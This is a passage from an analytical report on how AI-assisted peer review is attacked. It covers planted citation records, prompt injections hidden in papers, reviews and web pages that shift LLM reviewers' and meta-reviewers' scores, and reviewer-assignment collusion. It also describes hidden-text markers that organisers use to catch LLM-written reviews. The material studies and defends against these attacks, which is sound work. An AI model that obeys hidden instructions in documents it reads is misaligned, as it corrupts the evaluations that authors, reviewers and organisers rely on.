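They also acknowledge that an author, or an AI writing for one, could run their public tool before submission and replace every reference it flags. They would welcome this, because a real reference at least gives reviewers something to compare with the claim. That is a reasonable defence of publishing the tool, although a dishonest author can also use it to learn what will pass. Sakai and colleagues recommend that authors, reviewers and organisers share the same version of the database so that everyone gets the same result. This is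 fair to honest authors, but it means a dishonest one can test references in advance against the same check the conference will run.

Checking whether a source supports a claim is much harder than checking whether the source exists. The tool needs the text of the cited work, which may be behind a paywall, and has to judge whether a passage justifies the claim. *CiteShade* (2026), a study of attacks on systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, included a support check. Even without an attack, 29 of the 49 outputs that cited a source failed this check. Some of those citations may have been poor, but a conference that received flags at this rate would have to check most of its references by hand.

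Even a work that supports the claim may not deserve trust. Paper mills are businesses that sell authorship of papers. Pirelli (2026), in *Opening Pandora's box*, matched offers on social media with published papers and found 2,062 papers whose titles had been for sale, in the proceedings of 366 IEEE conferences. At one conference, they made up more than 23% of the papers. A citation checker would correctly report that these papers exist.

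### Planted records

Citation checkers treat bibliographic databases as evidence, but some people can write to them. The best-documented abuse is the "sneaked reference", which appears in the record a publisher registers for an article but not in the article itself. *Sneaked references* (2023) reported at least 5,978 of them among 65,836 references in three journals from one publisher. Someone had added them during DOI registration, and they mainly benefited two authors.

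*Detection of metadata manipulations* (Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger case. A reader had noticed that an article in the *International Journal of Innovative Science and Research Technology* had 237 citations three months after publication. The researchers compared the journal's Crossref records with its PDFs and found at least 80,205 sneaked references in 2,782 records, all citing the same journal. One paper received 6,059 of them. Some of these reached other services, including OpenAlex, which showed about 1,800 citations for that paper. The researchers saw no reason to think its authors were responsible.

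Sneaked references inflate the citation counts of real works, so they wouldn't directly make a checker accept an invented work. But they show that a publisher can register false information and that other databases will copy it. Two databases that agree may both have copied the same false record from Crossref, in which case a checker would be wrong to count them as independent confirmation.

Others have planted whole works in Google Scholar. For *The Google Scholar Experiment* (2013), Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas put six documents by an invented researcher on a university website. Google Scholar indexed them, and the citations in them raised the counts on real researchers' profiles. *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024) described a profile for a fictional author at a fictional university. Google Scholar indexed papers that didn't exist and counted their citations.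 It also kept counting citations from preprints that a preprint server had removed.

People often use Google Scholar to settle doubtful cases. Google Scholar blocks automated searches, so Hallucinator gives users a link to look up each flagged reference themselves. Stringhini and Blackburn found that some invented references do appear on Google Scholar, apparently because AI-generated papers on arXiv had cited them. No PDF seemed to exist for these works. A person who clears a flag because of a Google Scholar entry, without opening the paper, could therefore approve an invented reference even when nobody planted it deliberately.

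False records can also hurt honest authors. One survey in İlter's audit credited a *Nature* article to "Jo, A.", probably because a database had picked up the name of its illustrator, Paweł Jońca. In a survey of 97 researchers described by Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, 41.5% said they copied bibliographic entries without checking them. An outsider who corrupted a record could make a correct reference look wrong or spread an error through authors who trust the database.

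### Web pages and the models that read them

A web search finds works that databases lack, but it also lets anyone with a website supply evidence. CiteAudit's system retrieves the content of the top search results, including authors' homepages and institutional repositories, and passes it to an LLM. If the LLM finds that this content matches the reference, the system accepts the reference without searching scholarly databases. A convincing page about an invented paper might therefore be enough to get a reference to it accepted. Hallucinator instead labels a reference matched by web search "found on the Web", to show that this is weaker evidence than a database record.

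The page could also contain a prompt injection telling the LLM to accept the reference. Greshake and colleagues steered Bing Chat with text on web pages in 2023, but no published test of a citation checker includes this attack. The closest evidence comes from systems that check factual claims. The 2025 survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* describes attacks that changed a system's verdict by adding or rewriting evidence without changing the claim. One of them, Fact2Fiction, targeted AI agents that break a claim into parts and check each one. It used the agents' published justifications to write more effective false evidence.

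CiteAudit's system also stores references it has verified and immediately accepts a new one if it is similar enough to a stored one. This saves time, but if an attacker gets a false reference verified once, the system might accept it in every later paper. It might also accept a real reference with a small detail altered, because the altered version resembles the stored one. Shi and colleagues don't test either possibility.

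### What the benchmarks measured

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) assembles 2,526 references, of which 1,036 are sound and 1,490 contain errors. There are 14 types of error, grouped into three levels of difficulty. An easy error is a DOI that doesn't exist, a medium one is a real title with another paper's authors, and a hard one is a title with one or two words changed. The levels are based on how much work a person would need to do, which may differ from what is hard for an LLM.

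Most of the false references are real ones that were altered automatically, but the researchers wrote some by hand to evade particular checks. Those are the closest thing to a deliberate attack in any of these benchmarks.

The table shows selected results on the main public set of 1,119 references. Each LLM relied on what it had learned in training unless its entry mentions a search. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that 2% of the references are false, a rate Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference.

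| Checker | False references caught | Sound references flagged | Share of flags that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 22% | 4% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 23% | 6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 3% |
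| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 with searches for unclear cases | 99% | 4% | 35% |

The combination in the last row looks best by far, but Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark and treat its results as an upper bound. Changed titles and swapped authors were the hardest errors for almost every model to detect. An attacker who altered a real reference would therefore be more likely to escape detection than one who invented a DOI.

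With database searches, GPT-5.1 caught more errors but also tended to flag a reference as soon as one database lacked it, even though real works are often missing from at least one. When the researchers recalculated the results from three databases, flagging every reference missing from at least one wrongly flagged 73% of sound references. Flagging only those missing from all three reduced this to 5%. The second rule is less secure, because an attacker might then need to plant a record in only one database.

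Models also wrongly flagged recent papers more often. GPT-5.1's false-flag rate rose from 41% to 76% on papers from 2024 and 2025. But Claude Opus 4.7's rate stayed at about 7% in an earlier run of the test, though the model may have learned those papers in training.

CiteAudit has two sets of references. One contains 3,586 real references and 2,500 fakes that the researchers generated by changing titles, authors and other details. The other contains 2,889 real references and 467 faulty ones from actual manuscripts.

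| Checker | Generated set: fakes caught | Generated set: real references flagged | Manuscripts: faulty references caught | Manuscripts: real references flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |
| GPTZero, a commercial tool | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |
| CiteAudit's own system (Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL) | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |

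Shi and colleagues call the results on the two sets consistent, but GPT-5.2 went from no false alarms to flagging nearly half of the real references. Their supporting statistical test covers only the share of fakes that GPTZero caught. A tool's false-alarm rate on artificial errors therefore does not reliably predict its behaviour on real submissions.

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, July 2026) compared five publicly available citation checkers on 104 references from three documents. Badalova and Mayr had checked every reference by hand and found 33 with problems, such as invented works, wrong authors and incorrect DOIs.

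| Tool | Problems caught, out of 33 | Sound references flagged, out of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Every tool wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the sound references. The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 problems came from one document, so the ranking could easily change with other papers. Hallucinator did much better in its developers' test on 50 NeurIPS papers. It extracted 2,649 references and flagged 172, of which 107 proved to be invented or to have false authors. It therefore wrongly flagged about 2.6% of the sound references, compared with 39% in Badalova and Mayr's test. Organisers should measure the rate on their own papers before relying on either figure.

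All the models in these tests are older than the strongest ones of late 2026. Better models may make fewer mistakes when comparing records, but they would still depend on databases and web pages that other people can change.

### How conferences use the results

ICLR 2026 checked all its submissions for invented references. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* explains that the system looked up references in several databases and on the web. It had a "significant false positive rate" and wrongly flagged, for example, some references whose titles authors had translated into English. Area chairs checked the flagged references, then the programme chairs rechecked all of them, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper.

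ICLR desk-rejected papers with confirmed hallucinated references and let authors appeal. It desk-rejected 779 of about 19,500 submissions for all reasons, a high number that the chairs attribute partly to the reference check. They don't name the tool, but Fortune (2026) reported that the detection company GPTZero said ICLR had hired it to look for fabricated citations.

ACL 2026, a leading computational linguistics conference, rejected papers for invented references after it had already accepted them. Reviewers had earlier found such references in some submissions. While checking the final versions of accepted papers, the chairs found more than 100 that cited works that didn't exist. ACL's *Statement on Desk Rejecting Papers with Hallucinated References* explains that the chairs could use an automated system at that stage because the papers no longer had to be anonymous. Senior committee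 members confirmed each flagged reference before the conference rejected the papers. The authors had to resubmit through the normal process.

The late check was hard on authors who may already have planned their travel, but it covered references added after review. A tool that runs offline, such as HalluCiteChecker, could allow an early check without sending confidential papers to an outside company.

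Audits of published work confirm that peer review misses many invented references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed 100 invented references in 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, each of which had been read by three to five reviewers. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) used RefChecker to audit papers from ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and the security conference USENIX Security. It counted a reference only if the cited work didn't exist or the listed authors were substantially wrong, and ignored errors in the venue or year. About one in twenty of the 2025 papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security contained at least two likely cases. Scanning one whole venue cost about $0.04 per paper.

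That paper-level figure is far higher than Ansari's 53 papers would suggest, even though a paper needs two faulty references to be counted. Russinovich and colleagues call their cases "likely", and Badalova and Mayr's results for RefChecker are a reason for some caution. The audits also use different tools and definitions. Some count a real paper cited with invented authors as hallucinated, while others count it as an error.

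Other fields have the problem on a smaller scale. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 30 hallucinated references in 14 computing education papers from 2025 and 2026. Most of the references that first looked suspicious were ordinary errors or valid variants. None of these audits can show how many authors meant to deceive.

### Exhausting the people who check the flags

A low false-flag rate per reference can still affect a large share of papers. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 1% of sound references, and a paper has 50 of them. The chance that it flags none is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so it would wrongly flag at least one reference in about 39% of such papers. The table gives results for other rates, assuming that each reference has the same independent chance of a false flag.

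| Sound references wrongly flagged | Papers with at least one false flag | False flags per 1,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 50 |
| 1% | 39% | 500 |
| 3.7% (best combination in HALLMARK) | 85% | 1,850 |
| 16.1% (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in HALLMARK) | Nearly 100% | 8,050 |

False flags tend to cluster in papers that cite many theses, reports or works in other languages. This clustering reduces the number of papers with a flag, but not the total number of flags. For a conference with ICLR's 19,525 submissions and 50 references per paper, a false-flag rate of 1% would produce almost 10,000 false flags. At two minutes each, checking them all once would take more than 300 hours.

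An author could exploit a tool's false alarms by surrounding a false reference with many genuine but obscure works, which are hard for the tool to find. A tired checker who had cleared the first dozen flags might clear the false reference as well. A colluding group could do the same across many submissions and overload the process. Organisers might then raise the threshold for a flag or check only a sample, and either would help the attackers. No published case shows anyone doing this deliberately, but the false-alarm rates in the tests make it plausible.

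A good interface reduces the burden. Stringhini and Blackburn could sort the 172 flagged references from the NeurIPS papers in minutes. But they had far fewer flags than a large conference would, and nobody had designed those papers to waste their time.

The burden may become harder to justify if accidental errors become rarer. A late-November headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". If only 0.14% of references were false, as in İlter's audit, fewer than one in 100 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's flags would be correct at the rates measured in HALLMARK. Anyone checking a flag would then have even more reason to expect a false alarm, while the remaining false references would be more likely to be deliberate.

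## Meta-reviews, discussions and reviewer assignment

A distorted AI review changes a decision only if someone with more authority, usually the area chair, relies on it, either directly or through an LLM's summary of the reviews, the authors' response and the discussion. Experiments show that a slanted sentence in a review can reverse a model's verdict, but there is much less evidence about attacks through author responses and discussion posts. Attackers can also try to choose who reviews a paper, even if no AI reviewer is used.

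### What reaches an area chair's model

Many area chairs already use LLMs, often without rules. Kim, Deng and colleagues surveyed reviewers and chairs after ICML 2026 for *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). Of the 160 area chairs who answered, 75 had used an LLM for their duties. Among the 72 who described how, 46% had used it to combine the views in different reviews and 13% to deal with author responses. ICML gave reviewers a detailed policy on LLMs but gave area chairs no specific guidance.

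People with a stake in the result write the text that such an LLM receives, as with AAAI-26's discussion summaries. Authors could put an instruction to the LLM in their response, or falsely claim to have fixed a flaw that a reviewer found. A colluding reviewer could do the same in a review or a discussion post. A scan of the submitted PDF would miss all of this text because it isn't in the PDF. But other people do read the responses and posts, and they would probably notice an open instruction more readily than a misleading claim.

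The table shows how far researchers have tested each route. The survey by Wang and colleagues covers attacks on AI evaluation at length but describes none that use the last three routes in the table.

| Text that reaches the chair or the chair's model | Who writes it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction in the paper | Authors | Tested on AI systems with and without a meta-reviewer |
| A slanted statement in a review | Reviewers, or the LLMs they use | Tested on one model, though not as an attack |
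| An instruction in a review | Reviewers | No test in the survey |
| An instruction or false claim in an author response | Authors | No test in the survey |
| An instruction or false claim in the discussion | Reviewers and authors | No test in the survey |

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested slanted statements in *Beyond Final Decisions*. Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from 2024, wrote a summary, a critique and suggestions for each paper, then used them to decide whether to accept it. The researchers added a statement for or against acceptance to one of these texts and had the model decide again. Changes to the critique had the largest effect, reversing an average of 49% to 52% of decisions, depending on the dataset.

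Most of the effects shrank when the model also received the paper, but an unfavourable statement in the critique then reversed about 99% of decisions. The model accepted nearly every submission when it had the paper, so a favourable statement could change few decisions. A hostile reviewer might therefore influence such a model more than a friendly reviewer could. Yuan and colleagues tested blunt statements on a single small model, and a stronger model might give them less weight or detect that they don't match the rest of the review.

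*MMReview* (2025), a benchmark for AI reviewers, tests prompt injection in one task and has a model make the area chair's decision in another. Because the tasks are separate, they don't show whether an injection that distorts a review also changes the decision based on it.

### A meta-reviewer that never received the instruction

Some AI reviewing systems produce several reviews and have another model combine them. The AI Reviewer, part of a system that writes research papers automatically, works this way. AgentReview simulates authors and area chairs as well as reviewers.

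The October 2026 benchmark *Beyond Imitation* compared how these two systems and two others reacted to text injected into 50 rejected papers. The others were LLM-Review, which uses a simple prompt and gives no score, and the researchers' own Multi-Layered Review (MLR), which goes through the paper three times before writing a review. MLR ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and the other three on OpenAI models. The researchers recorded any score a system gave and also had GPT-4.1 estimate one from the review's text.

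| System | Score estimated from the review's text: clean, attacked | Shift | System's own score: clean, attacked | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLR | 7.30, 8.00 | +0.70 | 6.44, 6.70 | +0.26 |
| AI Reviewer | 7.16, 7.88 | +0.72 | 6.68, 8.00 | +1.32 |
| AgentReview | 5.51, 7.19 | +1.68 | 5.68, 6.11 | +0.43 |
| LLM-Review | 6.88, 9.30 | +2.42 | None | None |

All four systems reacted strongly to the injected text, according to the researchers. MLR noticed it in 8 of the 50 papers. It treated most of these as serious ethical violations and the others as accidents that the authors should correct. The researchers partly attribute the detections to the file format, because Claude received each PDF as both text and images, and the injected words were not visible in the images.

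MLR's small average shift makes it look more resistant than it is. Its shifts varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.46 points. If the estimated scores for the eight papers where it detected the text averaged 2 out of 10, the other 42 would have averaged about 9.1, well above the clean average of 7.30. The true figures may differ, but a few heavy penalties can hide large gains for attackers who go undetected.

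The AI Reviewer's text also changed little. The researchers suggest this may be because its meta-reviewer never received the injected instruction. Another possible reason is that its review form has a section on limitations, which the injected text did not mention. But the system's own score rose by 1.32 points. This could happen if the meta-reviewer wrote a balanced text but adopted scores from the distorted reviews. An area chair who looked mainly at the score would have been misled more than one who read the review.

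Keeping the paper away from the meta-reviewer still prevents an instruction in the paper from reaching it directly. But if all the reviews leave out a serious flaw, the meta-reviewer has no way to discover it. Giving it the paper would let it check the reviews but would expose it to the instruction again. An AI reviewer might also pass an instruction on to the meta-reviewer by copying it into a review, for example when quoting a passage, but the experiment did not test this.

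Researchers could test this better by attacking each stage separately. They could give the same meta-reviewer clean reviews, distorted reviews, and distorted reviews together with the paper. Comparing the results would show whether the separation helped or whether the AI Reviewer's form happened to suit this attack.

### From one review to the average

When only one review is distorted, the others dilute its effect on the paper's average score. Suppose a paper has four reviews, and an author's rewriting raises the score in one of them by 1.21 points, the average gain that Yang and colleagues measured. The paper's average then rises by about 0.30 points. If LLMs drafted all four reviews and reacted to the rewriting in the same way, the average would rise by the full 1.21 points.

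| Reviews that rise by 1.21 points | Rise in the average of four |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 1.21 |

Using different models would reduce the effect but not remove it. If one of the four reviewers used the model an author had targeted and the rest used others, the gains in Yang and colleagues' transfer test would raise the average by (1.42 + 3 × 0.88) ÷ 4, or about 1.02 points. Wang and colleagues report that AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* journals overlapped much more with one another than human reviews did. An area chair may mistake four similar reviews for independent agreement when the similarity comes partly from the models used.

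Four AI-assisted reviews of the same paper used to be rare. At ICLR 2024, at least 15.8% of reviews had AI assistance. If reviewers decided independently whether to use AI, about one paper in 1,600 would have had four such reviews. At ICML 2026, a commercial detector classed just 37% of sampled reviews as human-written for papers under the more permissive of the conference's two LLM policies. Again assuming independence, about one in six of those papers would have had four reviews with some AI involvement. Many of these reviewers may only have polished their own text, which need not affect the score, so the one-in-six figure is an upper limit on the problem.

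Even 0.30 points could matter near the acceptance threshold. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, modelled how reviewers' scores related to decisions at ICLR 2024 and 2025. In their model, each additional point in the average score adds 3.327 to the log-odds of acceptance. If a paper had a 50% chance, an extra 0.30 points would raise it to about 73%, and an extra 1.21 points to about 98%. Disagreement between reviewers slightly lowered the chance, but four reviews whose scores moved together would avoid that penalty.

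These percentages are probably higher than an attacker would achieve. Papers with higher average scores are normally better, and area chairs can also read the paper and the reviews. A chair who noticed that the praise was unfounded could disregard the scores.

### Evidence from real decisions

*The AI Review Lottery* (Latona, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) found that papers with an AI-assisted review did better at ICLR 2024, by 3.1 percentage points overall and 4.9 for borderline papers. The study used GPTZero to find reviews that probably had AI assistance, then matched each paper that had exactly one such review with a similar paper that had only human reviews. Both papers in a pair had the same number of reviews, and all but one of their scores were identical. The comparison therefore shows what tended to happen when an AI-assisted review replaced a human one.

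ICLR accepted 73.6% of the borderline papers (those whose other scores averaged between 5 and 6) when all their reviews were human. Scores in AI-assisted reviews were also 0.14 points higher than scores in human reviews of the same papers.

Latona and colleagues ran GPTZero on reviews from before ChatGPT to correct their estimate of how common AI assistance was. This doesn't correct mistakes about individual reviews, or distinguish reviewers who used an LLM to polish their writing from those who asked it for a verdict. Reviewers who use LLMs may also be more generous, or have less time to look for faults.

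Sharma and colleagues estimated LLM use in meta-reviews from how often certain words appeared, and found signs of it in up to 49% of ICLR 2025 meta-reviews. Among papers with similar reviewer scores, those with an LLM-assisted meta-review had about 24% higher odds of acceptance (for example, a chance of about 55% instead of 50%).

The model's own leniency doesn't seem to explain this. When the researchers had GPT-4o write meta-reviews from the reviews of 230 papers, it recommended accepting only 44, while ICLR had accepted 107. *MMReview* also describes a case in which the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT rejected a paper that *Nature Communications* had accepted, apparently because the reviews contained no scores from which it could infer the reviewers' preference.

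Sharma and colleagues suggest that area chairs may use LLMs mainly for acceptances, which are easier to summarise, and write rejections themselves. More lenient chairs may also be more likely to use LLMs. The detection method could also find more LLM use in acceptances even if chairs used LLMs equally often for rejections. It relies on word frequencies from the abstracts of computer science papers, and a meta-review that praises a paper may share more vocabulary with LLM-written abstracts than one that criticises it.

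Neither of these studies observed AI use directly or included an attack. They also cover conferences from 2024 and 2025, when reviewers had older models.

The randomised experiment at ICML 2026 avoids some of these problems. Kim and colleagues took papers whose authors allowed LLM use, randomly moved 1,686 of them to a ban, and left 15,191 under the permissive policy. That policy let reviewers use LLMs to understand papers and polish their reviews, but not to judge the work. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others, and their average scores were almost identical. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher.

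This is reassuring about the policy but is weaker evidence about the effect of AI use. In a related comparison with randomly assigned reviewers, the detector classed 48% of reviews under the ban and 35% under the permissive policy as human-written, so the policy changed AI use in only about 13% of reviews. If AI assistance raised a score by 0.14 points, as at ICLR 2024, the average difference between the two groups would be about 0.02 points. The margin of error in that comparison was about 0.07 points on ICML's six-point scale, too wide to detect a difference that small.

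The ICML result can therefore be consistent with *The AI Review Lottery*, but it makes it unlikely that permitting limited LLM use alone causes a large general rise in acceptances. Neither result shows what would happen if many authors deliberately optimised their papers for the models that reviewers use. Wang and colleagues conclude that evidence of such manipulation changing official decisions is still limited.

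### Steering a paper to a chosen reviewer

An author who can get a friend assigned as a reviewer doesn't need to deceive an LLM. Large conferences assign reviewers with software that uses reviewers' bids, keywords, and the similarity between a submission and each reviewer's earlier papers. *Making Paper Reviewing Robust to Bid Manipulation Attacks* (2021) found a realistic assignment system very vulnerable to dishonest bids. The computer vision conference CVPR and ACL Rolling Review have stopped using bids, so text similarity matters more in their assignments.

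Researchers have also attacked the text-matching step. Early attacks hid words in the PDF's text layer. Eisenhofer and colleagues (2023) then combined hidden text with visible edits, such as synonyms and changes to the bibliography, to add or remove particular reviewers. They tested this on 32 papers and 165 reviewers, using matching software that compares topics. Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah (2024) report in *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* that without the PDF tricks, the attack worked less than 70% of the time, even with heavy edits.

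Hsieh and colleagues tested a later system, SPECTER, without any hidden text. SPECTER is a language model that converts the title and abstract of a paper into a list of 768 numbers, called a vector. The similarity of two papers with vectors *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*u* · *v*) ÷ (|*u*| × |*v*|)

The software compares the submission with each paper in a reviewer's profile and uses either the highest or the average similarity as the reviewer's score.

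In the attack, the author and reviewer work together. Many conferences let reviewers remove papers from their profiles, so the reviewer keeps only those close to the submission. The author then makes small changes to the abstract so that it resembles those papers more closely but stays readable and consistent with the submission.

The researchers simulated this with data on 3,218 papers and 7,900 reviewers from NeurIPS 2023. They took reviewers who ranked 101st for a paper and counted how often the attack moved them into the top five.

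| What the colluding pair did | Reviewer reached the top five |
|---|---|
| Reduced the profile to the single most similar paper, without changing the abstract | 41% |
| Full attack on the profile and abstract | About 92% |

The attack in the first row is particularly hard for organisers to detect because the submission contains no sign of it. Honest reviewers also tidy their profiles, so a short list of papers is weak evidence of manipulation. When profiles contained several papers, using the average similarity instead of the highest reduced the attack's success from 49% to 32%. Conferences generally prefer the highest similarity because it seems to match expertise better, so this protection may make assignments worse.

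The pair can also test their attack in advance, because SPECTER is public and many conferences publish their reviewers' names afterwards. The researchers found that a colluding reviewer's rank among the NeurIPS 2022 reviewers predicted their rank among the 2023 reviewers, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.93 in four settings. The attackers therefore don't need the current list of reviewers.

People were not good at spotting the altered abstracts. In an experiment with 116 samples, participants complained about coherence or consistency more often when an abstract had been altered, but they also complained about some unaltered ones. An accused author could plausibly blame poor writing. The experiment used fully automated changes, and real attackers would probably correct any that looked odd.

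Most papers get three to six reviewers, so a place in the top five greatly improves the chances of an assignment. It does not guarantee one, since conferences also consider workloads, conflicts of interest and sometimes bids. After the researchers reported the weakness, the platform that manages the conferences added safeguards, and a major AI conference has used them.

Once a colluding author and reviewer have manipulated the assignment, the area chair receives the reviewer's report as an independent opinion. An LLM that summarises the reviews would have no basis for treating it differently from the others.

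### The OpenReview leak during ICLR 2026

The most serious recent attack on a conference's review process exploited the platform rather than an AI tool. On 27 November 2025, ICLR learned of a bug in OpenReview that exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed it within about an hour, but someone had already copied and circulated the details of more than 10,000 ICLR submissions, 45% of the total. The next day, the organisers found that a user had posted public comments naming the reviewers of 600 papers.

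Some authors and reviewers apparently tried to collude. People who were neither authors nor reviewers of the papers harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. ICLR also received reports that others might have known about the bug since 11 November, so the organisers couldn't tell which changes of opinion during the discussion were honest.

ICLR's organizers froze the discussion and moved every paper to a new area chair, so that attackers would no longer know whom to approach. They also restored all reviews and scores to their state at the start of the discussion, before the bug became known. ICLR later said that the new chairs had to read the reviews and the existing discussion and infer how the discussion would have ended. The chairs got extra time and could consult two colleagues on difficult cases.

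The reset removed honest changes along with suspicious ones. Research cited by Sharma and colleagues found that 19% to 25% of reviews normally change after authors respond. An author who had convinced a sceptical reviewer lost the higher score and had to hope that the new chair would see from the discussion that the reviewer had been convinced.

The bug also affected other conferences. The organisers of ACL and its European counterpart, EACL, warned that anyone who used or shared the leaked information could have their papers rejected and be banned for several years. ICLR banned community members who had taken part in collusion, threats or harassment, and rejected their submissions.

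ICLR's organisers found that the relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to earlier years, and took this as a sign that the reset had worked. The similarity is some evidence that the new chairs were not much stricter or more lenient overall. It can't show whether they reached the right decision on a particular paper, or whether anyone had influenced a reviewer before the discussion began.

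## Hidden instructions placed by organisers to catch AI-written reviews

Organisers can use the same weakness to find reviewers who rely on chatbots. Before sending out a paper, they add a hidden instruction for any LLM processing the file to include certain rare phrases in its review. A review that contains those phrases probably came from an LLM. ICML 2026 caught 506 reviewers this way, all of whom had agreed not to use LLMs, and rejected 497 papers as a result. Reviewers are very unlikely to use the phrases by coincidence, but the method misses most LLM use and works only while models follow hidden instructions.

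### How a marker works

ICML based its method on one that Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) developed in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. In their method, software picks a random phrase from a long list for each paper and hides text in the PDF that instructs an LLM to include the phrase in its review. The software then searches the paper's reviews for that phrase.

The researchers compared an invented citation, a set five-word opening and a rare technical term as markers of AI-written reviews. They used white text to hide requests for these markers at the end of 100 ICLR 2024 submissions, then asked each model for a review. The table shows how often the marker appeared, and how often it was still there after another LLM had paraphrased the review.

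| Marker | Possible phrases | GPT-4o | o1-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Survived paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | 109,989 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 94–100% |
| Five-word opening | 1,200 | 80% | 89% | 96% | 83% | 0% |
| Rare technical term | 1,000 | 82% | 45% | 95% | 85% | 81–95% |

All four models are much older than the strongest ones of late 2026. The invented citation was the most reliable marker, and it also appeared in 89% of GPT-4o's reviews of 52 grant proposals, so the method isn't limited to papers.

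The results depended on how each service read the file. When the researchers used a font that displayed different characters from those stored in the PDF, o1-mini included every marker, but Gemini 2.0 Flash included almost none. The position of the hidden text also affected the results. When it was in the middle of the paper, GPT-4o included the marker in 46% of reviews in one test and 21% in another.

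The researchers also asked GPT-4o whether the marked papers contained hidden text that would influence a review. It detected the request for a citation in 19% of papers and the other requests less often. In some of the cases where it detected a request, it still included the marker when they later asked it for a review.

### Why random phrases limit false accusations

Software that checks whether text sounds AI-written can repeatedly and wrongly flag a person whose natural style resembles an LLM's. A random marker avoids this problem because someone who never sees the hidden text can match the organisers' phrase only by luck, whatever their style.

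Suppose the list has *W* phrases and a human-written review happens to contain *v* of them. The chance that the organisers drew one of those phrases for this paper is *v* ÷ *W*. Across *n* reviews, the chance of at least one false match is no greater than the sum of the individual chances:

P(at least one false match) ≤ (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ) ÷ *W*

Statisticians call this probability the family-wise error rate. Rao and colleagues checked the method on 10,022 reviews from ICLR 2021, which reviewers wrote before ChatGPT existed. Together, the reviews contained about 320 of the possible citations, so the formula gives 320 ÷ 109,989, or about 0.3%. They then added 100 LLM-written reviews with markers. With the error rate limited to 1%, the test found all 100 and flagged none of the others.

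The technical terms did much worse because reviewers use such words anyway. The average review contained more than four of the 1,000 terms, which makes the sum far greater than 1, so the formula gives no protection. To get below the limit, the test has to discard some reviews or phrases before checking which phrase belongs to which paper. With the limit at 1%, it caught none of the 100 LLM-written reviews. With the five-word openings, it caught only 6%. A good list therefore needs to be long, and its phrases need to be rare in real reviews.

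ICML made the list longer and required two matches. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers drew two phrases for each paper from a dictionary of 170,000, so the chance of drawing any particular pair is below one in 14 billion.

The chance of wrongly flagging a review is higher than that, because a review can contain several of the phrases, and eight phrases form 28 pairs. The ICML organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review under the no-LLM policy at 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. They don't show their calculation, but the formula above would give about this figure if each of the roughly 53,000 reviews contained around eight phrases from the dictionary.

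The figure covers only mistakes caused by coincidence. It assumes that the software drew the phrases at random and matched them to the right papers, and that the phrases did not influence anyone who wrote a review without an LLM. A reviewer could match both phrases without using an LLM by quoting the hidden text to warn the area chair, or by including the phrases as a joke or a protest. ICML therefore had a person check every flagged review.

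### What happened at ICML 2026

ICML gave each reviewer one of two policies. Policy A banned LLMs at every stage, except for incidental use in tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. Policy B allowed reviewers to use LLMs only for help with understanding papers and polishing text. ICML warned in its rules that a breach could lead to the rejection of a reviewer's own submissions, but the rules did not mention hidden markers.

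Kim and colleagues report that authors required Policy A for 29% of main-track papers. Among reviewers, 16% preferred Policy A, 34% preferred Policy B and half accepted either. According to Agarwal and colleagues, nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to follow Policy A. This makes enforcement easier to defend, because the people caught had accepted Policy A's ban in advance.

The markers exposed 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1.5% of all reviews under Policy A. ICML deleted those reviews. It also removed 51 reviewers from the pool, along with all their reviews, because more than half of their reviews contained the markers.

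Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, who had to review because they had submitted papers. ICML rejected all 497 papers linked to them, about 2% of all submissions. This also punished co-authors, some of whom may have known nothing about the reviews. Other authors suffered too, because area chairs had to replace deleted reviews and some reviewers whose papers were rejected would probably stop responding.

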